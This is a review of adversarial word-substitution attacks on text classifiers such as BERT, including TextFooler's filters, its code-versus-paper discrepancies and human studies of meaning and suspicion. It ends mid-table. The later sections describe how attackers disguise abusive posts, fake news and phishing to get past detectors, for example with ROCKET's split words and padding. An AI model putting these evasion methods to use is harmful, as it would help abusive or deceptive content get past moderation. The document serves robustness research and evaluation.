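| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | The text gains no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
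| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | "a 5umm3r's day", with further misspellings |
| Non-suspicion | The text does not look altered | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

The last change keeps the meaning, but *gonna* looks odd in Shakespeare because it was first recorded in 1806. The constraints depend on the attacker's purpose. For example, someone who wants to get a plagiarised paper past a detector needs correct grammar, and a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework may look suspicious in an academic paper.

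Overlap is the easiest to compute. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the first into the second. Changing *possible* to *impossible* takes two insertions, while changing it to *feasible* takes three replacements, so a limit of two would allow the opposite but not the synonym. Such limits suit attacks that use misspellings, but they do not measure changes in meaning.

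Non-suspicion is the hardest requirement to check automatically. Morris and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell real passages from altered ones. TextFooler has no such filter; it checks pairs of words, parts of speech and short passages.

### Comparing two words

TextFooler's first filter looks up the original word and its replacement in the counter-fitted table. It computes the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between their vectors $u$ and $v$, and rejects the replacement if the cosine is below the similarity threshold $\tau$:

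$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} \ge \tau$$

The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, for instance, have a cosine of 0.8, so they pass if $\tau$ is 0.7.

Other attacks limit the distance between the vectors instead. Morris and colleagues point out that the two methods are equivalent when all vectors have length 1, because then

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues limits the squared distance to 0.5, which is the same as requiring a cosine of at least 0.75.

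The second filter compares parts of speech. In TextAttack's version, adapted from the released program, a tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, based on the word itself and up to four words before it and three after it. These labels are so broad that *face* and *faces* are both nouns, so the filter did not prevent TextFooler from producing "their computer animated face are very affective", an example that Jin and colleagues print.

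The paper describes this filter as keeping only replacements with the same part of speech, but TextAttack's version also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. Jin and colleagues list a failure in which a noun replaced a verb: "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". They explain that *biking* can be a noun as well as a verb. TextAttack's rule would allow this swap even if the tagger labelled both words correctly.

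### Comparing two passages

The third filter, unlike the first two, takes account of the meaning of the whole sentence. It turns the passages before and after the swap into vectors with USE, then compares them in the same way as the word vectors. Morris and colleagues report that USE's scores had a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on a standard test of sentence similarity. But that test contains many kinds of sentence pairs, while the filter has to compare passages that differ by a single word.

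Replacing one word in a long text hardly changes the vector for the whole text. TextFooler therefore compares only a window of 15 words, the changed word and seven on either side. This makes the check more sensitive, but edits that are far apart never appear in the same comparison.

### Where the program departs from the paper

Researchers who rebuild TextFooler from the paper's description get a different attack from the one that produced the paper's results. The comments in TextAttack's implementation list two differences, which have opposite effects.

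The TextFooler paper sets the threshold $\tau$ for cosine similarity between word vectors at 0.7, but TextAttack's developers found that the released program uses 0.5. This widens the largest permitted angle between two word vectors from about 46 degrees to 60, so the program considers looser synonyms than the paper describes.

The second concerns passages. The usual formula for angular similarity divides the angle, in radians, by π, so that the result lies between 0 and 1:

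$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \theta = \arccos(\cos\theta)$$

The released program leaves out the division. With a threshold of 0.5, it therefore requires $1 - \theta \ge 0.5$, so the angle can be at most 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The cosine of 0.5 radians is 0.88. The intended formula would have required $1 - \theta/\pi \ge 0.5$, which allows any angle up to $\pi/2$:

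| Similarity, with a threshold of 0.5 | Largest angle | Lowest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - \theta$, as in the released program | 29° | 0.88 |
| $\cos\theta$, as the paper describes the filter | 60° | 0.50 |
| $1 - \theta/\pi$, as apparently intended | 90° | 0 |

The error made the filter much stricter. With the intended formula, the same threshold would have rejected only pairs of vectors more than a right angle apart (a cosine below 0), which is almost nothing. To reproduce the released program's behaviour with the correct formula, TextAttack raises the threshold to $1 - 0.5/\pi$, or about 0.841.

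TextAttack's version of the filter also skips the comparison if a text has fewer than 15 words, and the code in TextAttack's *Sentence Encoder Class* records a similarity of 1. The review about "impossibly contrived situations", which TextFooler altered in the worked example, has 12 words, so it would not get a sentence check. Neither would most of the second sentences in SNLI and MNLI, since they average eight and 11 words respectively.

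In longer texts, TextAttack's version compares each edited text with the one just before it, not with the original. If two edits fall in the same window and each turns the window's vector by the permitted 0.5 radians in the same direction, the final vector is 1.0 radian from the original, a cosine of 0.54. A third edit could bring the angle to 1.5 radians and the cosine to 0.07. These are the largest possible angles, and real edits will often turn the vector in different directions. If the filter compared every edited text with the original, the cosine could not fall below 0.88 after any number of edits.

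According to the text of the TextFooler paper, the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) compares each altered version with the original, but the paper's printed algorithm compares it with the version before the current swap, as TextAttack does. The algorithm uses the original only at the last swap, when TextFooler chooses the successful candidate most similar to it.

### What the sentence filter contributes

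Jin and colleagues tested the sentence filter by removing it and attacking BERT again:

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy after the attack, with filter | Without filter | USE similarity, with filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20 | 11.5% | 6.2% | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 13.6% | 11.2% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| SNLI | 8 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
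| MNLI | 11 | 9.6% | 7.9% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Removing the filter made the attack easier in every case, but only slightly for SNLI. Jin and colleagues note that SNLI sentences generally have fewer than 20 tokens, and that USE is less sensitive to changes in meaning in such short texts.

Another possible reason is that the filter seldom rejected anything in SNLI. Even with the filter, the average similarity there was 0.45, which is below 0.5 on any of the three scales above, although the attack changed only one or two words per sentence. A strict filter would have let through few sentences with such low scores. The released program may have relaxed the check for short texts, as TextAttack's version does.

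The sentence-similarity filter seems to have affected some short sentences. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced *expressive* with *affective* when the filter was on and with *diction* when it was off. *Diction* is a noun, so the part-of-speech filter should have removed it. The tagger may have taken it for an adjective because it came after *very*.

Jin and colleagues list two other failures besides "is motorcycle". One replaces the verb *shows* with another verb, *testify*, in the sentence about ransom money, which has only nine words. The other replaces *kid* with *girl* in a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence describes a kid in a red hat who is running, "a kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not. The swap looks minor and would do no harm in a film review. A general similarity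 score does not account for which details matter for the label.

A random sample of attacks that Morris and colleagues ran with TextFooler's settings contains more serious failures. In one film review, "always watchable yet hardly memorable" became "always watchable yet just memorable", which changed BERT's classification from negative to positive. TextFooler could remove this negation because its list of stop words protects *not* and *never* but omits *hardly*. In a longer review, "why either is impossible" became "why either is conceivable". Counter-fitting pushes apart only the antonym pairs on its lists, so other opposites can remain close enough to pass.

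### Checking grammar and fluency

TextFooler relies on its part-of-speech filter and its list of stop words to keep the grammar intact. Morris and colleagues tested its output with LanguageTool, a proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of those from the genetic attack. People rarely make some of these errors. Across 3,115 altered texts from both attacks, cases of *a* before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294. Wrong verb forms after words like *can't*, as in "i can't compares", rose from 25 to 328.

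An attack can also use LanguageTool as a filter during the search. TextAttack's filter counts the errors in the original and altered texts, and by default rejects the altered text if it has more. It compares only the totals, so a swap that removes one error and adds another passes. Another TextAttack filter uses a model instead of rules. The model is trained on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable English or not, and the filter requires the altered text to have a similar number of acceptable sentences as the original.

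A third approach uses a language model to judge whether the words are likely. One option is to limit the perplexity, which for a text of $n$ words is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Replacing one word in a 20-word text with a word 100 times less likely raises the perplexity to about 63, if the other probabilities stay the same. In a 200-word text, the same replacement raises it only to about 51. A limit on perplexity can therefore miss a very unlikely word in a long text.

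TextAttack's language-model filter avoids this by comparing only the probabilities of the original word and its replacement. It accepts the swap if

$$\log p(\text{new}) > \log p(\text{old}) - m$$

where $m$ is the largest drop allowed. With natural logarithms and $m = 2$, the new word has to be more than about 13.5% as likely as the old one. If the old word had a probability of 4%, the new one would need at least about 0.54%.

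Such a filter measures only whether a word is expected, so it can let opposites through.

### How many candidates are synonyms

Filters would matter less if most of the candidates were suitable to begin with. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined news items that another team had attacked with TextFooler. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, they collected 30 candidates from each of three sources and sorted them with the help of WordNet. A typical list contained:

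| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in a wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the same word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitted vectors did best, but even they gave a synonym in the right sense for only about one in every four or five words that TextFooler replaced. For example, in one altered news item, "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight" became "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight", and a "manned rocket" became a "desolate bomb".

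Taking candidates from WordNet itself doesn't solve the problem. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements made by PWWS and found that 75.4% were synonyms of the original word in a different sense, while only 20.2% matched the sense in the text. One replacement changed a news item so that a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood had instead analysed "his lineage".

These counts use WordNet as the standard, which is strict. WordNet lists broader terms separately from synonyms, so *dog* would count as an "other word" for *puppy*, though many sentences could use either. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the "other words", and some of the 27 are probably acceptable. They also used a program to decide which sense of a word the writer meant, and its mistakes could have put good synonyms in the wrong column. But they point out that even a synonym in the right sense may not fit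 the words around it. The printed examples leave little doubt that most candidates are poor, but 0.22 is better read as a count of dictionary synonyms than of usable words.

### Which bad swaps the filters catch

Chiang and Lee next tested whether the usual filters can find the few good candidates. They mixed synonyms in the right sense with one type of bad replacement at a time. For a filter that accepts every word above a cosine similarity threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are good, and recall is the share of good words that are accepted. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the filter's performance across all thresholds. In their set-up, a perfect filter scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

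| Right-sense synonyms mixed with | Score of the word-vector filter |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in a wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter is very good at rejecting antonyms, which counter-fitting trains the vectors to separate. It is only slightly better than chance at rejecting replacements that match the wrong sense of the original word. No threshold could fix that, since each word has one vector for all its senses.

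The lowest score is below 0.5, which means that other forms of a word, such as *compares* for *compare*, tend to be closer to it than its synonyms are. Making the filter stricter by raising the threshold therefore removes synonyms first and leaves mostly changes of tense or number.

To test the sentence filter, Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each news item, using one type of replacement at a time, and measured USE similarity over the same 15-word window as TextFooler. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did, and synonyms for the word's sense in context scored no higher than synonyms for another of its senses. Even with random common words as replacements, the average cosine similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. Comparing whole texts gave still higher scores, and other sentence encoders behaved similarly. Chiang and Lee suggest this is to be expected, because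 most encoders do not learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

Researchers tested LanguageTool on 1,039 sentences in which it had found no errors, changing an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to wrong forms. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence. It would probably miss most attacks that change a single verb.

Together, these weaknesses explain the output of TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and checks grammar with LanguageTool. Readers rated its texts as closer in meaning to the originals than TextFooler's. But the strict thresholds favour other forms of the same word, and LanguageTool misses many of those that are ungrammatical. Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted's replacements were often ungrammatical forms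 of the original word. TFAdjusted also made the change from *film* to *films* that caused BERT to misjudge a review, although the altered sentence is grammatical.

### Attacks on the similarity model

USE and BERTScore are neural networks, so an attacker can fool them as well. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example in which the first sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side, and the second, "Two men are sitting down", follows from it. Two word swaps change the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the target model correctly changes its answer to "contradiction". USE gives the two versions a cosine similarity of 0.93, above the 0.88 that TextFooler's program requires, so an attack would count the new answer as the target model's error, when the similarity model made the mistake. Morris calls such cases second-order adversarial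 examples, and uses "first-order" for changes that preserve the meaning and fool the target model.

Morris attacked the similarity models directly to find out how easily this happens. The attack replaces at least three words with antonyms from WordNet and succeeds if the similarity stays above the threshold. A language-model filter with $m = 2$ keeps the new words plausible. One successful attack changed "it may please those who love movies" to "it may displease those who hate movies" and "young science fiction fans" to "old science fiction fans", with a cosine similarity of 0.92 between the original and altered texts.

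Morris then ran an ordinary synonym attack at the same thresholds. A good similarity model should let many synonym attacks through before it lets many antonym attacks through. To score this, Morris plotted the synonym attack's success rate against the antonym attack's as the threshold varied, then divided the area under the curve by the product of the two highest success rates. A perfect model would score 1. For example, an area of 0.105 with highest rates of 0.7 and 0.3 gives a score of $0.105 / (0.7 \times 0.3) = 0.5$.

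USE scored higher than BERTScore in all nine combinations of dataset and target model. Its scores ranged from 0.383 to 0.730, and BERTScore's from 0.290 to 0.590. The gap was sometimes tiny, as with short film reviews and BERT as the target, where the scores were 0.383 and 0.382. Morris concludes that USE works as a filter and that BERTScore is nearly useless, but also notes that neither scored especially high. The result is a problem for GBDA, which relies on BERTScore to preserve meaning.

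At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples are real errors by the target model. That inference is weaker than the comparison between USE and BERTScore, because nobody checked whether the synonym attack's successes had kept their meaning. Its candidates also came from WordNet without regard to sense, the same method that led PWWS to choose so many words with the wrong sense. An ordinary attack can also change the meaning without using antonyms, for example by replacing *blood* with *lineage*.

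### Trained scores and language models as judges

More recent work often replaces USE with a score trained on human ratings, or asks a large language model whether two texts mean the same thing. A 2024 contest at the CheckThat! Lab used BLEURT, one such score, to measure how well attacks preserved meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a paper by one of the entrants, reports that only 11% of the adversarial examples in a manual check had kept their meaning, far fewer than the automatic scores implied. In a subset that the team read themselves, about half the examples contained new false information, including one that changed "professional athlete" to "professional maid".

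The report attributes part of the gap to averaging. The contest's program split each text into sentences, scored each original sentence against its altered version, and averaged the scores. The texts had six sentences on average. If five sentences are unchanged and score 1, and the sixth scores 0.4, the text scores 0.9. A person who reads the whole text will still notice a change such as an athlete becoming a maid.

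Large language models do better, at least on texts that nobody has selected to fool them. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on whether two texts were equivalent with those of two people, on 150 examples. It used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

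$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa was 0.680 between the model and one person, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two people. If everyone had called half of the pairs equivalent, a kappa of 0.65 would mean agreement on about 82% of them. By this measure the model judged as well as another person would have, but the two people often disagreed with each other.

Language models that judge edits can make different mistakes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used two models to check edited reviews, where each edit was supposed to change only one aspect of the text. gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of human raters on whether an aspect had stayed the same in 92% of pairs, slightly more often than a single rater did. Qwen3-32B agreed less often, in 77% to 84% of pairs, mostly because it reported changes that the raters had not. gpt-oss-120b accepted between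 58% and 68% of edits with one type of deliberate error, a change in the strength of an opinion. When both models had to approve, at most 18% of these edits were accepted.

The full set of rules for accepting an edit, which also covered fluency, rejected 84% of the failed edits and about half of the correct ones. In that data, about 83 of every 100 edits were correct. The rules would keep roughly 42 of those and three of the 17 failed edits, so 94% of the remaining edits would be correct. Losing half of the correct edits may be acceptable to someone building a dataset.

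The same error rate is far more damaging under attack, because an attack can try many edits and needs the judge to wrongly accept only one. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 16% of bad edits, and an attack finds ten bad edits that change the target model's answer. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of the ten is $1 - 0.84^{10}$, or about 83%. A judge can therefore agree closely with people on ordinary pairs and still approve many invalid adversarial texts.

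Similar evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which examined language models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Such judges usually agree very well with people on fixed test sets. But on 6,442 answers that people had checked, in settings typical of adversarial tests, they did little better than chance on average and substantially overestimated how often attacks had succeeded. Judging harmfulness is different from judging whether two texts mean the same thing, but the problem was similar because attacks and changes of target model had produced texts unlike those used to validate the judges.

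Some researchers who accept language models as judges also ask people. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack that uses only the target's labels, cites findings that GPT-4o's evaluations correlate well with human judgement. It also had ten volunteers label altered film reviews as positive or negative.

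## What human readers notice

The published results look contradictory largely because the studies asked readers different questions: whether an altered text still fits its label, whether it still means the same, and whether a computer altered it. TextFooler's texts usually keep their label but often lose part of their meaning, and readers suspect that a computer altered more than half of them.

### "Similar" is an easier test than "same meaning"

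Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 film reviews and 100 SNLI pairs altered by TextFooler. Two university-educated native English speakers did each task. Their labels for the altered and original texts agreed for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. They rated the grammar of the altered reviews 4.01 out of 5 on average, against 4.22 for the originals, on a scale starting at 1. They also rated each altered sentence as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the averages were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI.

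Morris and colleagues asked more people a harder question. They took 100 successful TextFooler attacks from each of three sets of reviews and collected ten ratings of each from paid online workers. The workers saw the original and changed texts with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". The average was 3.28, close to "not sure" and below the 4, or "agree", that Morris and colleagues had proposed as the minimum for an attack that claims to preserve meaning.

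The average was 3.37 on short film reviews alone, so the choice of texts does not explain the contrast with Jin and colleagues' 0.91. The wording of the question probably explains much of it. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. "I loved the film" and "I hated the film" share three of their four words. Highlighting the changes also makes them harder to overlook.

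In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed workers one word swap at a time, taken from attacks on news items and Yelp reviews. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of TextFooler's swaps averaged 3.88 when workers saw only the two words and 3.47 when they also saw the surrounding words. The average for PWWS fell further, from 3.83 to 2.70, because many of its synonyms belong to another sense of the word.

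People can misunderstand even a question about meaning. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing *good* with *bad* preserves the meaning of a sentence. Hauser and colleagues added a note that the question was about meaning and that fitting the same context was not enough.

The largest of these studies is a survey of 378 people by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They asked whether the altered text preserved the original's meaning, with the answers "no", "somehow", "almost" and "yes" counting from 1 to 4. TextFooler averaged 2.47. The last column of the table converts each scale so that the lowest possible answer is 0 and the highest is 1:

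| Study | What people judged | Average for TextFooler | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Whether a film review was similar to the original | 0.91, from 0 to 1 | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whether highlighted changes preserved a review's meaning | 3.28, from 1 to 5 | 0.57 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Whether an altered review preserved the original's meaning | 2.47, from 1 to 4 | 0.49 |
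| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one swap preserved the meaning of a fragment | 3.47, from 1 to 7 | 0.41 |

The conversion is rough because "somehow" on one scale may not match "somewhat disagree" on another. Still, only the question about similarity received a score near the top.

### From single swaps to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues used their ratings to estimate how many of TextFooler's successes are valid, by which they mean that every swap preserves the meaning. Among the swaps shown in context, 24% scored above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree". If $q$ is the share of acceptable swaps and $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words, then

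$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two swaps 5.8%, and a text with three 1.4%. Averaged over the attacks TextFooler made, the estimated chance is about 4%.

The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text when they see several changes. But it could also make the estimate too low. Suppose half the texts have easily replaced words, and 48% of their swaps are acceptable, while the other half have no acceptable swaps. The average is still 24%, but 11.5% of texts with two swaps would be valid, twice as many as the formula gives.

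The estimate is also weak evidence about whether the attacks change a review's correct label. Under this definition, one imperfect swap makes a text invalid, even if every reader would still call the review negative. Hauser and colleagues conclude that the attacks succeed mainly by feeding BERT poor text, and that BERT is much more robust than the success rates suggest. That conclusion is fair if the attacks must produce faithful paraphrases, but a model that misclassifies a clumsy but plainly negative review has still made a mistake.

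### Label, meaning and suspicion in one survey

Dyrmishi and colleagues measured all three in one survey, which covered nine word-swapping attacks on film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first read five altered texts mixed with five originals, one at a time. They labelled the sentiment of each text and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they compared other altered texts with their originals.

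| | Originals | TextFooler | All nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers gave the expected label | 88.8% | 85.9% | 71.9% |
| Readers suspected a computer | 21.4% | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| Clarity of meaning, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.72 | 2.60 |
| Meaning preserved, from 1 to 4 | – | 2.47 | 2.11 |

TextFooler's 85.9% is not significantly below the 88.8% for the originals. But the TextFooler figure comes from only 192 ratings and has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so a modest loss is possible.

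If a review praises the acting, the script and the music, readers will still call it favourable after an attack has garbled two of the three. But one strange word can be enough to make them suspicious, and TextFooler often inserts rare words. In Hauser and colleagues' attacks on news items, the median original word occurred 736 times in the classifier's training data and the median replacement only 18 times.

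Because the same people judged both label and suspicion, their answers set limits on the share of TextFooler's texts that kept their label without arousing suspicion. Readers did not suspect 38.5% of the texts and gave the wrong label to 14.1%, so that share is between about 24% and 39%. For the original texts, the same calculation gives 67% to 79%.

An attack can avoid readers' suspicion but make them less likely to give the text its expected label. Readers suspected 50.6% of the texts made by BAE, which takes its replacement words from BERT, but gave the expected label to only 55.4%, little better than chance.

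Readers were more suspicious of altered texts when they found the meaning less clear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they found "very clear", which is close to the rate for the original texts.

The survey may overstate how suspicious ordinary TextFooler texts look. Readers were more suspicious when an attack had changed more words, and Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many heavily altered texts. TextFooler usually changes about 17% of the words in a short film review, but only 43 of the 192 ratings for TextFooler were for texts with at most 20% of the words changed.

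Morris and colleagues chose successful attacks at random and still got similar results. Their workers labelled 57.0% of the film reviews changed by TextFooler as computer-altered, along with 18.6% of the originals. On an equal mix of the two, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they called a review altered, they were right about three-quarters of the time.

People in both studies were told to look for alterations made by a computer. Someone reading messages on a phone, with no reason to expect alterations, might notice fewer. But the rate of false alarms on original texts shows that the instruction alone did not make people suspect everything.

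Dyrmishi and colleagues told readers how many words an attack had changed and asked them to pick out that many. Readers found only 54.7% of TextFooler's changes, though picking at random would have found roughly a quarter, given how many words the attack had changed in these texts. People with professional proficiency in English suspected 64.6% of all altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and bilinguals.

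### A puzzling result about grammar

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people found more grammatical errors in altered texts they believed a person had written than in those they suspected, and conclude that grammar does not explain suspicion. A mistake in the analysis may be a simpler explanation. Participants answered the question "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that the text had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, the result is reversed, and readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found correct, as one would expect.

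A reversed answer would also explain two other odd results. According to the survey, people saw fewer errors as an attack changed more words, although LanguageTool found more. People also found the most errors in texts from the CLARE attack when they read them alone and the fewest when they compared them with the originals, while BERT-Attack had the opposite pattern. Only the raw data could confirm that the answer was reversed. Until someone checks, the survey is weak evidence that grammatical errors don't matter to readers.

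### Fluent reviews with a different verdict

Xu and colleagues got a less favourable result for labels and a better one for naturalness. Their crowd workers read 50 short Yelp reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a small neural network. The workers rated 74% of these as good paraphrases. They also rated 74% as natural, compared with 72% of a set of originals. But they chose the original sentiment for only 69% of the altered reviews, compared with 86% of the originals. They chose the opposite sentiment for 21% of the altered reviews and could not tell for the rest.

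It probably helped TextFooler that the question about naturalness did not mention computers and that the attack could change at most seven words per review. The figure for sentiment may be lower because the texts were restaurant reviews, which Xu and colleagues note tend to express their verdict in plain words such as *awesome* and *awful*. An attack may have to replace those words to change the model's answer, and a weaker word can change the reader's answer too. Xu and colleagues say that all the attacks they tested in this way "cheat" to some extent by reversing the sentiment. The test used only 50 texts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

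### T-PGD's readers

Yuan and colleagues ran a smaller human test of T-PGD. They mixed 100 original film-review sentences from SST-2 with 100 altered by T-PGD and 100 altered by BERT-Attack. Three judges, who did not know where each sentence came from, labelled all 300 and rated their grammar and fluency from 1 to 5.

| Sentences | Expected label | Grammar and fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 92% | 4.63 |
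| Altered by T-PGD | 68% | 3.52 |
| Altered by BERT-Attack | 48% | 3.41 |

The judges did no better on BERT-Attack's sentences than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. They chose the original label for only 68% of T-PGD's sentences, although T-PGD's average USE similarity was 0.92, the highest of the attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested against BERT on SST-2. One word can reverse a sentence's sentiment without lowering the USE score much, and T-PGD selects its sentences by that score. If the sample is typical, counting only the sentences that judges gave the original label would lower T-PGD's success rate against BERT from 97.0% to about 66%.

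TextFooler may preserve labels better than T-PGD, but their figures of 85.9% and 68% come from different readers and different texts. Both studies also tested BERT-Attack, and readers gave its texts the expected label 48% of the time in one study and 71.1% in the other. A difference that large between studies could account for the whole gap between T-PGD and TextFooler. A fair comparison would show the same people texts from both attacks.

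### Longer texts and freer rewriting

Most of these studies used short reviews, in which three or four odd words stand out. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested people with experience of academic writing on scientific papers. They distinguished papers altered by TextFooler from unaltered ones 63% of the time. When they knew a paper had been altered, they identified the altered paragraph 26% of the time. With BERT-Attack, they did no better than chance (50%) on the first task and identified the altered paragraph 8% of the time. In the survey of short reviews, readers had suspected BERT-Attack slightly more often than TextFooler, so BERT-Attack's changes may be harder to notice than TextFooler's only in longer texts.

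Readers can also find whole rewrites harder to fault than word swaps. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 people compared statements with summaries of the events described, and found rewritten deceptive statements as realistic as the unmodified ones. This test is looser than those above because a rewrite can change many details and still fit the summary, and because participants weren't asked whether a computer had written it.

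People still give lower ratings to texts that score well on automatic measures. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), a program rewrote English sentences to make them harder to translate. The rewrites scored as well as the originals, or slightly better, on automatic measures of naturalness and grammar, but people who rated them from 1 to 100 found them somewhat less natural and grammatical.

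Some human tests show which of two attacks is better, but not whether it is good enough. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), two annotators chose which of two altered versions better preserved the meaning and read more naturally. The version they chose may still have changed the meaning. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses a similar comparison, but with GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of people. *destroR* relies on an automatic similarity threshold and lists the lack of human checks on meaning and labels as a limitation.

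### Does an attack have to go unnoticed?

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether readers suspect a change. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) holds that practical attacks need changes that readers do not notice, partly because people and grammar checkers easily spot misspellings and broken syntax. It accepts noticeable changes only in texts meant for training more robust models. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also holds that changes must be imperceptible, and explains that researchers use automatic substitutes for human checks because human checks are slow and expensive.

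Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that someone who posts abuse cares mainly about getting past the filter and having the insult understood, and that whether readers notice the tampering is secondary. In their view, keeping the changes small matters more when researchers want good training examples.

They compare two ways of disguising an offensive post. In one, PWWS replaced a swear word and the word "place" after it with "bally topographic", which makes no sense. A real attacker would more likely put a space inside the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end. To imitate such people, Chen and colleagues built ROCKET, a program that splits and misspells words and adds distracting ones. Three annotators then scored how much of the harmful meaning each attack had preserved, from 0 to 2:

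| Attack | Fake product reviews | Abusive posts |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| ROCKET | 1.78 | 1.98 |

TextFooler did well on fake reviews but poorly on abuse, probably because a fake review is still fake when its adjectives change, while an insult depends on a few words. A model that detects abuse relies on those same words, so TextFooler replaces them first.

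ROCKET's changes are obvious. Its settings for abusive posts add 180 copies of "peace" to posts that, in one dataset, average only 14 words. On that dataset ROCKET succeeded on 72.4% of posts and TextFooler on 10.4%, although TextFooler was at a disadvantage because it had access only to the filter's decisions and not its confidence scores. A simple rule against repeated words would presumably stop this version of ROCKET, but an attacker could then switch to another trick.

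Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that adversarial text must seem natural when people will read it. Fake news, spam and phishing have to persuade someone after they pass the filter. In one example, an attack on a fake news story introduced the name "Donald Hobo", which might get the story past a detector but would hardly convince a reader. An awkwardly worded phishing email fails for the same reason.

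The two positions differ less than they seem to. Both require the harmful content to remain after the text is changed. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, and put meaning ahead of fluency only where an attacker must choose between them. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the system and the attacker.

How much an altered text can differ from normal writing depends on what the attacker needs from the reader. An abuser needs readers to understand the message, and a phisher also needs them to trust it. A developer looking for a model's mistakes only needs the correct label to stay clear. TextFooler suits the developer best, since most of its short reviews kept their label with readers even when they looked odd, but that oddness would make it a poor choice for a phisher.

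## Measured success rates and what drives them

TextFooler's best-known results come from 2019, when Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Later papers still quote these figures:

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate | Words changed | USE similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
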